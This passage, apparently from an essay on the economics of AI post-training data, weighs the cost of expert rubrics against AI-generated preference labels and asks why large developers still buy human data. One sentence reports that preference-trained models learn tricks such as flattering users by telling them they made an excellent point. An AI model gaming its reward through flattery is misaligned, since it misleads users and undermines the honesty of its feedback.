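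The price per label doesn't reflect how many times this kind of work can be reused. Suppose an expert charges $500 to write a task and a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model can use to grade any answer. If the model being trained attempts the task 10,000 times, the expert's work costs five cents per attempt, less than crowdworkers charged for one comparison in AlpacaFarm. Comparisons lack this advantage because each covers a single pair of answers and goes out of date as the model changes.

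### Why large developers still pay people

One explanation for these purchases is that the savings went mainly to groups that previously could not afford preference training. Zephyr and Tülu 3 needed no purchased human labels. More recently, Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher ran fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning in a matter of weeks on a single multi-GPU machine. Cheap labels helped, but the researcher also started from an open recipe, which avoided most of the experiments that make up over 90% of the cost of each post-training stage at Ai2. Small groups also benefit from models that others paid to develop. GPT-4 generated the labels in UltraFeedback, and Olmo 3 was trained partly on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

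On this view, large developers keep buying human data because they can afford it and a small gain in quality is worth more to them than to smaller groups. Lambert noted in 2024 that human data could look cheap compared with GPUs. Some large developers also have legal reasons to buy it, since companies such as OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. Academic groups have largely stopped worrying about such terms, but companies with more to lose may still worry about them.

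The other explanation is that AI labels aren't good enough for the work that remains. The shift toward experts supports this, as do the experiments with AlpacaFarm, where human labels gave a better model, and Skywork, where human curation gave most of the improvement. Lambert expected developers to keep paying for tasks that experts do reliably and models can only attempt, and to stop buying ordinary written instructions, where models had already overtaken people. He also predicted that companies would buy GPUs instead of data whenever they could, and doubted that vendors would keep growing over the long term. Vendors have since grown quickly, but largely by moving to harder work, so his forecasts for simple labels and expert work have both held up fairly well. *Feeding the machine* describes a further limit: preferences, whether human or AI, are a crude signal, and models learn tricks such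 as telling users that they have made an excellent point.

The two explanations could both be true, and purchases alone can't distinguish between them. Purchases are good evidence that a developer spending its own money thought human data was worth buying. They don't show that the developer was right, because nobody sees the model it would have trained without that data.

Recipes have the same weakness when used as evidence. Lambert believes that Ai2's recipe was simple partly because the organization was small, and that distillation from specialists suits companies with many teams. Developers also copy one another, but they don't always agree. Timbers pointed out that Moonshot and Z.ai change the randomness of the policy's answers in opposite directions during reinforcement learning, and each reports that its own direction is right. He suspects that fashion also partly explains the move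 away from preference training. Nvidia kept a conventional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super after most other developers had dropped theirs, and it reported large gains.
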